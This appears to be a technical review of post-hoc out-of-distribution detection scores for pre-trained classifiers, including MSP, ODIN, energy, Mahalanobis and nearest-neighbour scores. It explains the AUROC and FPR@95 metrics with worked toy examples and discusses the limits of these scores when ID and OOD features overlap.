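# Post-hoc out-of-distribution scores for pre-trained classifiers, and their limits when features overlap

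## What does a post-hoc detector do, and how is it judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). The task matters most for classifiers, because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its training classes. A post-hoc detector lets an already trained classifier reject an input as "none of these". It computes a single score from the network's internal values, without changing the network's weights. The score should be high for ID inputs and low for OOD inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest such score, along with standard tasks and metrics for testing it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) benchmarked 40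 methods, about half of them post-hoc.

### The score and the threshold

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs and is shown an airplane. The classifier must label it as one of the two animals, and nothing in the training ensures an even split between them, which would indicate doubt. If the airplane happens to share the visual cues that separate cats from dogs, the classifier can label it a cat with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

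The network's feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, the values in the penultimate layer, which are called the image's features. The classification layer turns the features into one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. If the airplane gets a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.95. The logits are computed only from the features, so any property of the image that the extractor discards is missing from both.

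A score *s*(*x*) is any number computed from these quantities for an input *x*. Here, a higher score always means more like ID, though some papers, including OpenOOD v1.5, use the opposite sign. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline score is the largest softmax probability, which is 0.95 for the airplane. Given a threshold *τ*, the detector accepts *x* as ID if *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ* and rejects it otherwise. With *τ* = 0.9, the detector accepts the airplane, and the system reports a cat. After a rejection, the system can call for a human, move to a safe state or decline to answer.

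Practitioners usually set *τ* using only ID data. They score a held-out set of ID images and choose the value that 95% of them reach, so the detector rejects the other 5%.

The reasons for working post-hoc are largely practical. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) notes that post-hoc methods need no retraining, don't reduce ID accuracy, and don't require OOD examples, which nobody has before deployment. The alternatives in *Open-world Machine Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), either change how the network trains or train it on auxiliary outliers. Zhang and colleagues' results show the effect on accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, with a standard ResNet-50 network, every post-hoc method keeps the classifier's 76.18% accuracy, while the retrained versions range from 72.81% to 76.55%. These figures measure accuracy before any images are rejected. A detector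 that rejects 5% of familiar images will also reject some that the classifier labels correctly.

Many scores, however, contain a constant that researchers commonly choose using OOD images. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tuned their detector on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset they then tested on. Zhang and colleagues reserve a separate OOD validation set, and Krumpl and colleagues tune on a mixture of ID and OOD images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how this tuning affects reported results. Choosing a single constant on the designated validation set did not inflate them. Choosing it on the target dataset raised the reported AUROC (a measure explained below) by 0.52 percentage points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100, and more flexible fits inflated it much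 further.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

An image can differ from the training data in two ways that call for opposite responses. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines semantic shift as a change to classes that had zero probability in training, such as an airplane shown to a network trained only on cats and dogs. Covariate shift changes the distribution of images but not the relation between image and label, as when drawings of dogs replace photographs. A detector of new classes should reject the airplane and accept the drawing. Some researchers set a different goal, failure detection, in which an image counts as ID exactly when the model classifies it correctly. From here on, OOD refers to new classes unless stated otherwise.

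The two kinds of shift are not always clearly distinct. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles and then shown a cat. Going by the training labels, the cat is a new class. But the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is just an animal with an unfamiliar appearance. Which description fits depends on the boundary the network learned and can't be determined from the labels alone.

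Researchers also sort OOD inputs by difficulty into near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD datasets differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD datasets also have an obvious change of style or domain. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues group datasets by image content, with other small pictures of objects as near-OOD and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet-1K has too many varied classes for that, so they group its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors handled them. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by construction, and the grouping can't be used as evidence that closeness of meaning causes the difficulty.

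Seven datasets recur in the experiments. SSB-hard comes from *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), which selected the data by distance in meaning from the ImageNet-1K classes. NINCO comes from *In or Out?* by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023). They inspected every image themselves, after finding ImageNet-1K objects in about a quarter of a sample from Textures and two-fifths of one from SSB-hard.

| Dataset | Contents | Use |
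|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small colour images in 10 classes | ID |
| ImageNet-1K | about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes | ID |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs of plants from 110 species | far-OOD |
| Textures | 5,640 images sorted by 47 visual patterns | far-OOD |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,807 images in 637 classes, hand-picked from the larger ImageNet-21K | new classes with little covariate shift |
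| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 ImageNet-21K classes close in meaning to ImageNet-1K | near-OOD |
| NINCO | 5,879 images in 64 classes, individually checked | near-OOD |

### AUROC and FPR@95

Suppose a detector gives four ID images the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four OOD images the scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each ID image with each OOD image makes 16 pairs. The ID images at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each score higher than all four OOD images, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than only those at 0.3 and 0.2. The ID image therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, a fraction of 0.875.

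This fraction is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting half, so computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

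A working detector needs a threshold, and FPR@95 measures performance at one. It is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. With only four ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so *τ* can be no higher than 0.4. The OOD images at 0.6 and 0.5 then pass too, so the detector accepts half of the OOD images despite a respectable AUROC of 0.875. This happens because one ID image has a low score. Raising *τ* to 0.7 would reject that image along with every OOD image.

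The two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders. Suppose a second detector scores the ID images 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the OOD images 0.95, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One OOD image outscores every ID image, so the AUROC falls to 12/16, or 0.75. But a threshold of 0.6 keeps all the ID images and admits only one of the four OOD images. The second detector is therefore worse than the first by AUROC but better by FPR@95. The rankings differ because AUROC averages over all pairs of ID and OOD images, while FPR@95 depends on where the lowest-scoring ID images lie relative to the OOD images.

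The same thing happens with real networks. Liang and colleagues report the baseline score for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.818 for random Gaussian noise and only 0.704 for shrunken photographs from another dataset. Yet at the 95% threshold it accepted more of the noise images (95.4%) than of the photographs (82.2%). The noise images must have scored below most ID images but above nearly all of the lowest-scoring 5%, so the AUROC was fair even though the threshold rejected few of them.

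Published values of FPR@95 are not always comparable, because some papers treat ID as the "positive" class and others OOD, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) point out in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. The choice changes FPR@95 but not AUROC. In the first toy example, if OOD is the positive class, the detector must reject all four OOD images, and it also rejects one in four ID images. FPR@95 is therefore one quarter, compared with one half under the original convention. Liang and colleagues treat ID as positive, as this report does, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive.

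The choice of positive class also affects how well the metric reflects deployment. The threshold depends only on ID data when ID is positive, but changes with each OOD test set when OOD is positive, although a deployed detector must use one threshold for all of them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a single threshold on Liang and colleagues' detector, for a network trained on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to keep 95% of ID images, the detector missed 4.3% of one OOD dataset, 11.4% of a second and 50.9% of a third, which consisted of house numbers and on which its AUROC was 0.899.

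Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. On one pairing of datasets, Liang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.953 for the baseline and found that it accepted 34.7% of OOD images. Suppose 10,000 images arrive and 1% of them are OOD. The detector rejects about 65 of the 100 OOD images, but it also rejects 495 (5%) of the 9,900 familiar ones, so fewer than one in eight rejected images is OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size.

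Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a measure that also rewards a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, because the exact threshold matters less when the gap is wide. They acknowledge that simply rescaling the scores changes their measure. AUROC and FPR@95 depend only on the order of the scores, so they can be used to compare detectors with different kinds of scores, such as a probability and a distance.

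### Overlap and entanglement

A detector can perform poorly because of the features or because of the score, and the two problems need different fixes. Imagine that each image has just two features, so we can plot it as a point on graph paper.

In the first drawing, the ID images sit at (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), and the OOD images at (2,1), (2,2), (3,1) and (3,2). Two OOD images land exactly on two ID images. This is an example of overlap, which means that both kinds of input produce features in the same region with positive probability. A score computed from the features has to give coinciding points the same value. If these are the only points, the best possible score ranks the column at 1 highest, then the column at 2, then the column at 3. The ID image then scores higher in 14 of the 16 ID-OOD pairs, counting each tie as half, and keeping every ID image means accepting half of the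 OOD images. The first toy detector had the same results, but here no other formula can improve on them. In general, the features alone limit how well any score computed from them can separate ID from OOD images.

In the second drawing, the ID images sit at (10,0), (−10,0), (0,10) and (0,−10), and the OOD images at (6,6), (6,7), (7,6) and (7,7). No points coincide, and a straight line through (11,0) and (0,11) separates the two groups. A natural score for a detector built only from the ID images is closeness to the centre of the ID cloud. Every ID image lies 10 units from the centre and every OOD image lies less than 10, so this score ranks all the OOD images above all the ID images, for an AUROC of 0. The ID images also give no clue to the right line, because they are arranged symmetrically and the OOD images could have fallen in any of the four corners. This is an example of entanglement,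 where the features still carry the difference between ID and OOD, but mixed with other variation, so that ID data alone do not isolate it.

Li and colleagues draw the same distinction under the names "indistinguishable" and "irrelevant" features. To tell the cases apart in a real network, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on features labelled ID or OOD. The probe is a diagnostic tool, because a deployed detector lacks these labels. In Lee and Kang's results on 11 ImageNet networks, a score fitted on ID data alone reached an average AUROC of 0.891, while a linear probe reached 0.989 on fresh images from an OOD dataset it had trained on. The features therefore held much more information about the difference between ID and OOD images than the score used. On OOD datasets absent from its training, the same kind of probe reached only 0.917, so most of its advantage came from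 recognising a particular dataset rather than from recognising that a class was new.

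## How do scores built on the classifier's outputs work, and when do they fail?

The simplest post-hoc scores use only the classifier's outputs, meaning the logits or the softmax probabilities. If *f*ₖ is the logit of class *k*, the softmax probability of that class is

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the classes.

### Scores from the probabilities

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 baseline is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability or MSP. Its value is a poor measure of confidence because the exponential function turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so the softmax rarely gives an even spread, even for an input that belongs to none of the classes. But detection only requires familiar images to score higher than unfamiliar ones, and they usually do. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave typeface letters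 to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 92%, yet MSP still separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 0.85. For a CIFAR-10 network and photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 0.95. For text classifiers tested on subjects left out of training, it ranged from 0.75 for newsgroup posts to 0.95 for one collection of Reuters news stories.

Entropy uses all the class probabilities instead of only the largest. It equals −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. The score is the entropy with its sign reversed, so that more confident predictions score higher. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. In practice the two scores give similar results. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform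 distribution, which ranks inputs exactly as the entropy score does, and its AUROCs were close to those of MSP. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports both scores for CIFAR-10 networks trained with the standard loss. The AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 0.862 for entropy and 0.861 for MSP, and against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 0.884 and 0.882. The AUROC varied much more between training runs than between the two scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 on SVHN, because some of the networks labelled house numbers as CIFAR-10 objects with high confidence.

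Liang and colleagues' detector from 2017, called ODIN, also uses the largest softmax probability but changes two things before computing it. The first is to divide every logit by a constant *T*, the temperature:

*S*(*x*; *T*) = maxₖ exp(*f*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ/*T*).

Dividing all the logits by the same temperature, *T*, never changes which class comes first, but it can change which of two images scores higher. Liang and colleagues describe a photograph of a dog whose logit for "dog" is close to its logit for "cat" and far above those for vehicles. Such a photograph might have logits of 8, 7, 0 and 0, and an OOD image 4, 1, 1 and 1. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the dog scores 0.73 and the OOD image 0.87, because the dog's probability is split mainly between two classes. At *T* = 10, the dog correctly scores higher, at 0.36 against 0.31. As *T* grows, the ranking depends increasingly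 on the average gap between the largest logit and the others, which is 5.7 for the dog and 3 for the OOD image. One logit close to the largest has little effect on that average. In their experiments, the benefit levelled off above a temperature of about 100.

ODIN's second change is to the image itself. It moves every pixel by a small amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the top probability:

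*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ log *S*(*x*; *T*)).

A step with a small *ε* raises the logarithm of the score by about *ε* times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for ID images than for OOD images with the same score, so the step moves the two groups' scores apart. When *ε* is large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse. The step also requires a backward pass through the network and a second forward pass, which the other scores in this family don't need.

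For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN reduced the share of accepted OOD images from 82.2% to 44.3% on the shrunken photographs. It helped much less with new classes from the same source. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD, FPR@95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. The larger gains also depended on tuning *ε* on images from each OOD dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for *ε* so that it needs no OOD images.

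### Scores from the logits

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. For example, an image with logits (5, 1, 0) and another with logits (10, 6, 5) have the same gaps between classes and therefore the same softmax probabilities, even though every logit of the second image is higher by 5.

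| Score | Formula | (5, 1, 0) | (10, 6, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest *p*ₖ | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Negative entropy | Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ | −0.129 | −0.129 |
| ODIN at *T* = 10, without the pixel step | largest *p*ₖ after dividing logits by *T* | 0.439 | 0.439 |
| Maximum logit | largest *f*ₖ | 5 | 10 |
| Negative energy | log Σ exp(*f*ₖ) | 5.02 | 10.02 |

The first three scores can't separate these images at any threshold. The last two can, because they depend on the overall level of the logits as well as the gaps between them.

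*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit as a score for classifiers with many classes. ImageNet-1K contains groups of classes that look alike, and a network may divide its probability among them. MSP is then low for a familiar image whose exact class is hard to pick. The largest logit can stay high because logits don't have to sum to a fixed total. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC only from 0.901 to 0.902. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, it raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.87 on Textures and from 0.79 to 0.83 on photographs of scenes.

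Hendrycks and colleagues' largest average gain in AUROC, from 0.760 to 0.858, was for a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Most of the gain came from artificial images and textures. AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 on computer-generated blobs, but only from 0.61 to 0.64 on photographs of 69 kinds of scene absent from training, where FPR@95 was slightly worse. As with ODIN, detection improved least for new classes of the same general kind as the training data.

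The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits. They define the energy of an image as

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σₖ exp(*f*ₖ/*T*)

and use −*E*(*x*) as the score, normally with *T* = 1. This log-sum-exp is never below the largest logit and never exceeds it by more than the logarithm of the number of classes. When one logit is well above the rest, the two scores nearly coincide, as they do in the table.

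Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp, which is the negative energy. These two terms rise together, so the subtraction removes the level. For the two images in the table, it gives 5 − 5.02 and 10 − 10.02, both about −0.02. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave a CIFAR-10 image an MSP of 1.0 and an SVHN image an MSP of 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

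The standard loss could make the level of the logits reflect familiarity. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. The log-sum-exp mostly follows the largest logit, so Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the score of ID images overall. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR@95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on Textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852 even though FPR@95 improved. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, where *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) reports an average FPR@95 of 80.4% for MSP, 74.6% for ODIN and 73.6% for energy.

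Liu and colleagues also claim that energy is "theoretically aligned" with the probability density of the inputs, so that a low score would mean a rare kind of input. Morteza and Li show that this need not hold. In their one-dimensional example, two equally common classes follow bell curves with variance 1, centred on 2 and −2. The logits 2*x* − 2 and −2*x* − 2 give exactly the right class probabilities at every point. The log-sum-exp is 2 at *x* = 2, the centre of a class, but 10 at *x* = 6, where the density is about 3,000 times lower. The rare input therefore gets a much higher energy score, as if it were more familiar. MSP does no better, as it is above 0.999 at both points and slightly higher at *x* = 6.

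Another pair of logits, −(*x* − 2)²/2 and −(*x* + 2)²/2, gives the same class probabilities at every point, but its log-sum-exp does follow the density. It is about 0 at *x* = 2 and −8 at *x* = 6. The standard loss depends only on the class probabilities, so it is the same for both pairs and doesn't favor the second. The loss alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the level of the logits reflects familiarity, which needs to be checked on each network.

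Researchers still build on both scores. Several methods alter the network's activations and then compute the energy. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) call the maximum logit the simplest and most powerful method, but found that some of the next-largest logits also carry useful information. Adding them, with the number chosen for each network, cut FPR@95 by 6.73% on an ImageNet-1K benchmark.

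### Doubt about which class applies

Li and colleagues (ICML 2025) object to all scores built on the classifier's outputs. They argue that these scores measure uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to, while OOD detection needs to determine whether it belongs to any of them. The scores can therefore mislead when a familiar image is hard to assign to a single class, or when an unfamiliar one falls clearly on one side of the boundaries between classes. The second problem appeared when Li and colleagues gave photographs of dogs to a small network trained only on automobiles and trucks. The network labelled many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on the dogs covered the same range as its confidence on real trucks.

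To test the first case on a larger scale, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one label. A photograph showing objects from two of the 1,000 classes has two correct labels, so high doubt about the class is appropriate, but the photograph is still ID. They tested five networks: two ResNets, two vision transformers (ViTs) trained on ImageNet-1K, and a much larger transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data. The scores indicated much more doubt for the multi-label photographs than for other ID images. The AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6, well below the result for ImageNet as a whole.

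The multi-label images are a deliberately hard subset, so the AUROC of 0.6 does not describe the average performance of these scores. But the test does isolate the mechanism, because the photographs come from the same distribution as the rest of ImageNet and differ in having several valid labels. The AUROC was low for output scores generally, including the maximum logit and the energy, which limits how much the maximum logit can be expected to help. In principle, neither of those two scores would suffer if two objects in the same photograph both got high logits.

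For the second case, Li and colleagues tested output scores on the "Striped" category of Textures. Every score performed close to chance at separating these images from ImageNet, because the networks were as confident about stripes as about familiar objects. This is weaker evidence than the multi-label test, because "Striped" is one of 47 categories and Li and colleagues picked it as an example of failure. Some of the confident labels may also be correct, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in Textures.

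A broader test covered 14 ImageNet networks, including ResNets, transformers and ConvNeXt V2 models, with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as the OOD datasets. Averaged over all combinations, MSP had an FPR@95 of 66.5%, and maximum logit, energy and entropy were also above 60%. Even on the largest network, the transformer ViT-G/14, MSP accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD as in-distribution.

The averages combine datasets with different results. On a ResNet-50, replacing MSP with the maximum logit reduced the share of accepted Textures images from 66.2% to 54.4% but increased the share for ImageNet-OOD from 77.4% to 80.4%. On ViT-G/14, it reduced the share for both. The level of the logits carries some information that MSP lacks, but on the smaller network it didn't help detect images of new classes that look like ordinary ImageNet photographs.

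These error rates alone don't show that class doubt causes the errors. If ID and OOD images had overlapping features, their output scores would overlap too, whatever kind of doubt the scores measured. The multi-label test is more direct evidence for Li and colleagues' explanation, because it varies class doubt while keeping every test image ID.

Their language experiment has a different weakness. They used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on ID sentence pairs was 96.3%. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, every output score had an FPR@95 of at least 0.95. This is no better than chance, since a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs at random also accepts 95% of other inputs. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so it is a covariate shift under the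 definitions used here, and a detector of new classes should accept it. The result shows that output scores miss a change of source, but it is little evidence that they miss new classes.

QNLI, the second text dataset, fits the question better because its task, deciding whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question, is different. Li and colleagues report an FPR@95 above 0.92 on QNLI in their main text, but their table shows 0.83 for MSP and entropy and 0.88 for maximum logit and energy. By either set of figures, scores built on BART's outputs flag few of the QNLI pairs as unfamiliar.

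The results of *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) also fit this account. The paper compared scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. MSP and GEN, a generalised form of entropy, were the best at finding ID images that the classifier had mislabelled, a task for which doubt about the class is the right thing to measure. Under stronger shifts, scores that use the geometry of the features did better on convolutional networks. On a transformer, the consistently competitive scores included one that uses gradients and one that measures how well the features can be reconstructed from a compressed description. The paper's main measures differ from AUROC because they count accepted mistakes.

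### The case for output scores

The simple scores (MSP, maximum logit, entropy and energy at *T* = 1) are still used because they need no training data at test time, have no constants to tune, and add almost no computation to running the classifier. More elaborate scores often don't improve on them by enough to justify the extra storage, computation and tuning.

Li and colleagues accept that MSP tends to match the best results, even on the more careful benchmarks, and give this as a reason for using it to illustrate the problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also describes MSP as a general-purpose baseline that is not easy to beat. In their review of earlier benchmarks, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a 2022 comparison in which MSP often beat more complex scores at detecting failures, and a 2023 study of medical images in which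 none of the advanced alternatives beat it consistently. But they also cite a 2025 medical benchmark of 24 post-hoc methods, in which scores computed from features did best in most settings. The ranking evidently depends on the data and the task.

Since MSP works at all, a classifier's uncertainty about the class must carry some information about novelty. An image of something new often lacks the cues that would push one logit far above the others. Li and colleagues found that, across 54 networks, the AUROC of MSP rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, networks with similar accuracy could differ a good deal on ImageNet-OOD, depending largely on their pre-training data.

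Rejecting confusing ID images can be useful when a system aims to avoid any wrong answer, because the classifier is more likely to mislabel them. It does more harm when the aim is to flag new classes, because ambiguous but familiar images then cause false alarms. Lowering the threshold to accept these images also accepts unfamiliar images with the same scores.

### From features to logits

Output scores can also miss information that the features contain. The classification layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features but only 1,000 logits for ImageNet-1K, so many different feature vectors give the same logits. An OOD image can therefore have features unlike those of any ID image and still produce the same logits as one of them. A score that uses the features directly could, in principle, detect that difference.

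If two images have identical features, they get identical logits, and therefore identical scores from MSP, entropy, maximum logit and energy. ODIN is a partial exception because its pixel step uses the gradient through the whole network, so the two images can have different features after the step.

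## How do scores built on distances between features work?

Another family of post-hoc scores uses the features directly. Before deployment, the detector stores a summary of the training images' features. At test time, it measures how far a new image's features lie from that summary. The score is usually the negative of this distance, so closer images score higher. The methods differ in what they store and how they define distance.

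### Mahalanobis distance

The best-known of these scores comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). The detector stores the average feature vector of each class, *μ*ₖ, and one covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the training features spread around their class averages. For a test image with features *z*, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class *k* is

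MDₖ(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*ₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*ₖ),

and the score is −MDₖ(*z*) for the closest class.

The effect of Σ⁻¹ is easiest to understand along directions in which the features are uncorrelated. The formula divides the squared deviation along each direction by the variance of the training features in that direction, then adds up the results. Suppose there are two such directions, with variances 4 and 0.04. An image 2 units from the class centre along the first has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, while an image 1 unit away along the second has a squared distance of 1²/0.04 = 25. The second image is farther from the centre by Mahalanobis distance but closer by Euclidean distance. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how unusual each deviation is, and the first image is one standard deviation from the centre while the second is five.

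This weighting helps when OOD images vary along some direction in which ID images hardly vary. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found this pattern in a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K. When they recomputed the score from subsets of the directions, it detected OOD images best using mainly the low-variance directions.

The same weighting magnifies noise. Suppose new ID images vary a little more along the second direction than the training images did, with a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.2. That direction then adds 4 to their squared distance on average, instead of 1, and its contribution varies between images by even more than 4. An OOD image 3 units out along the first direction gains only 9/4 = 2.25, which this variation can easily hide.

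The score assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and that these distributions all have the same shape. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* traces the idea to linear discriminant analysis, in which Gaussian classes lead to class probabilities of the softmax form. The survey supports the assumption by noting that choosing the class with the nearest centre, by Mahalanobis distance, classifies images about as well as the softmax or better. This test only checks whether the right centre is nearest, but detection also depends on how the distances are distributed.

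One reason to share a covariance matrix between classes is to avoid numerical problems when classes have too few examples (*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, 2022). For example, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, while ImageNet-1K has about 1,200 training images per class. A matrix fitted to a single class would have zero variance in hundreds of directions and therefore no inverse.

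The original method also changed the pixel values slightly to move the input towards the closest class, much as ODIN does, and combined distances from several layers. Many later comparisons use only the penultimate layer.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The relative version, from a 2021 paper by Ren and colleagues, also stores the mean and covariance of all the training features without regard to class. It subtracts the distance to this overall cloud, MD₀, from the distance to each class:

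RMDₖ(*z*) = MDₖ(*z*) − MD₀(*z*).

In the example, suppose the class centres are spread out along the first direction but coincide along the second, so that the overall variance is 40 along the first and still 0.04 along the second. For a class centred at the overall mean, the first image now gets 1 − 4/40 = 0.9 and the second gets 25 − 25 = 0. The subtraction has cancelled the contribution of the direction that doesn't distinguish the classes. This helps if that direction contains only noise, but if OOD images differ from ID images mainly along it, the relative score discards the information that would best separate them.

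The subtraction helps much more on some networks than on others. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compiles benchmark results for both scores. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC was 0.554 with the plain Mahalanobis score and 0.770 with the relative one. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the figures were 0.790 and 0.801.

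### Which networks suit the Mahalanobis score?

Janiak and colleagues tested 22 publicly available transformers from families including ViT, DeiT3, BEiT v2, EVA-02, CLIP and DINOv2. The networks differed in size, in pre-training data and in whether they had been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The ID data were ImageNet-1K, and the OOD datasets were NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of web photographs. The study included no convolutional networks.

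The average FPR@95 of the plain Mahalanobis score ranged from 25.3% to 56.5%, depending on the network. The relative score had a lower average on 15 of the 22 networks. It improved most on networks that were not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, such as an EVA-02 model tuned on ImageNet-21K, where FPR@95 fell from 56.5% to 36.7%. On DINOv2, which was trained without labels, FPR@95 rose from 33.8% to 41.4%. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of FPR@95, which was 35.7% for a ViT with 78.5% accuracy but 43.5% for a network with 83.5% accuracy.

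Janiak and colleagues then looked for properties of the ID features that would predict these differences. The best summary they found multiplies two quantities, and a lower product went with better detection:

- The local intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary within a small neighbourhood. They estimated it from how quickly the distances grow between an image's nearest neighbour and its 50th.
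- The within-class spectral slope describes how quickly the variance around the class centres falls from the most variable direction to the least. It is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the variances, taken without its sign.

The slope controls how unevenly the Mahalanobis formula weights different directions. In the earlier example, an ID image 0.4 units from its class centre has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 0.04 if it deviates along the first direction and 4 if along the second. A steeper slope increases this difference, so the distances of ordinary ID images vary more.

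The predictor is useful for describing these networks, but it is less certain to hold for others. Janiak and colleagues chose it from many candidate properties using the same networks on which they report the correlation. It also behaves differently within a single network than across networks. They rescaled each feature vector by dividing it by its length raised to a power *β*, where *β* = 0 changes nothing and *β* = 1 gives every vector length 1. For most networks, their rule picks the *β* at which the product is highest, although a lower product is better when comparing networks. They acknowledge that the relationship within a network need not match the one across networks.

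Choosing *β* this way lowered the average FPR@95 over 21 networks from 40.4% to 37.2%. Mahalanobis++, which uses *β* = 1 for every network, averaged 37.6%, so rescaling with a fixed *β* gave nearly all of the gain. MSP averaged 51.6% on the same networks.

### Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity

The *k*-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) stores the training features, usually after scaling each vector to length 1. At test time, it finds the distance from the new image's features to the *k*-th closest stored vector. It assumes that the features of ID images lie close to those of training images, but it assumes nothing about the shape of a class.

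This flexibility matters when a class forms more than one cluster. Suppose the images of one class form two tight groups, at −3 and 3 along some direction. Their average is 0, where there are no ID images. The Mahalanobis score rates an OOD image at 0 as perfectly typical, even though the nearest training image is about 3 units away.

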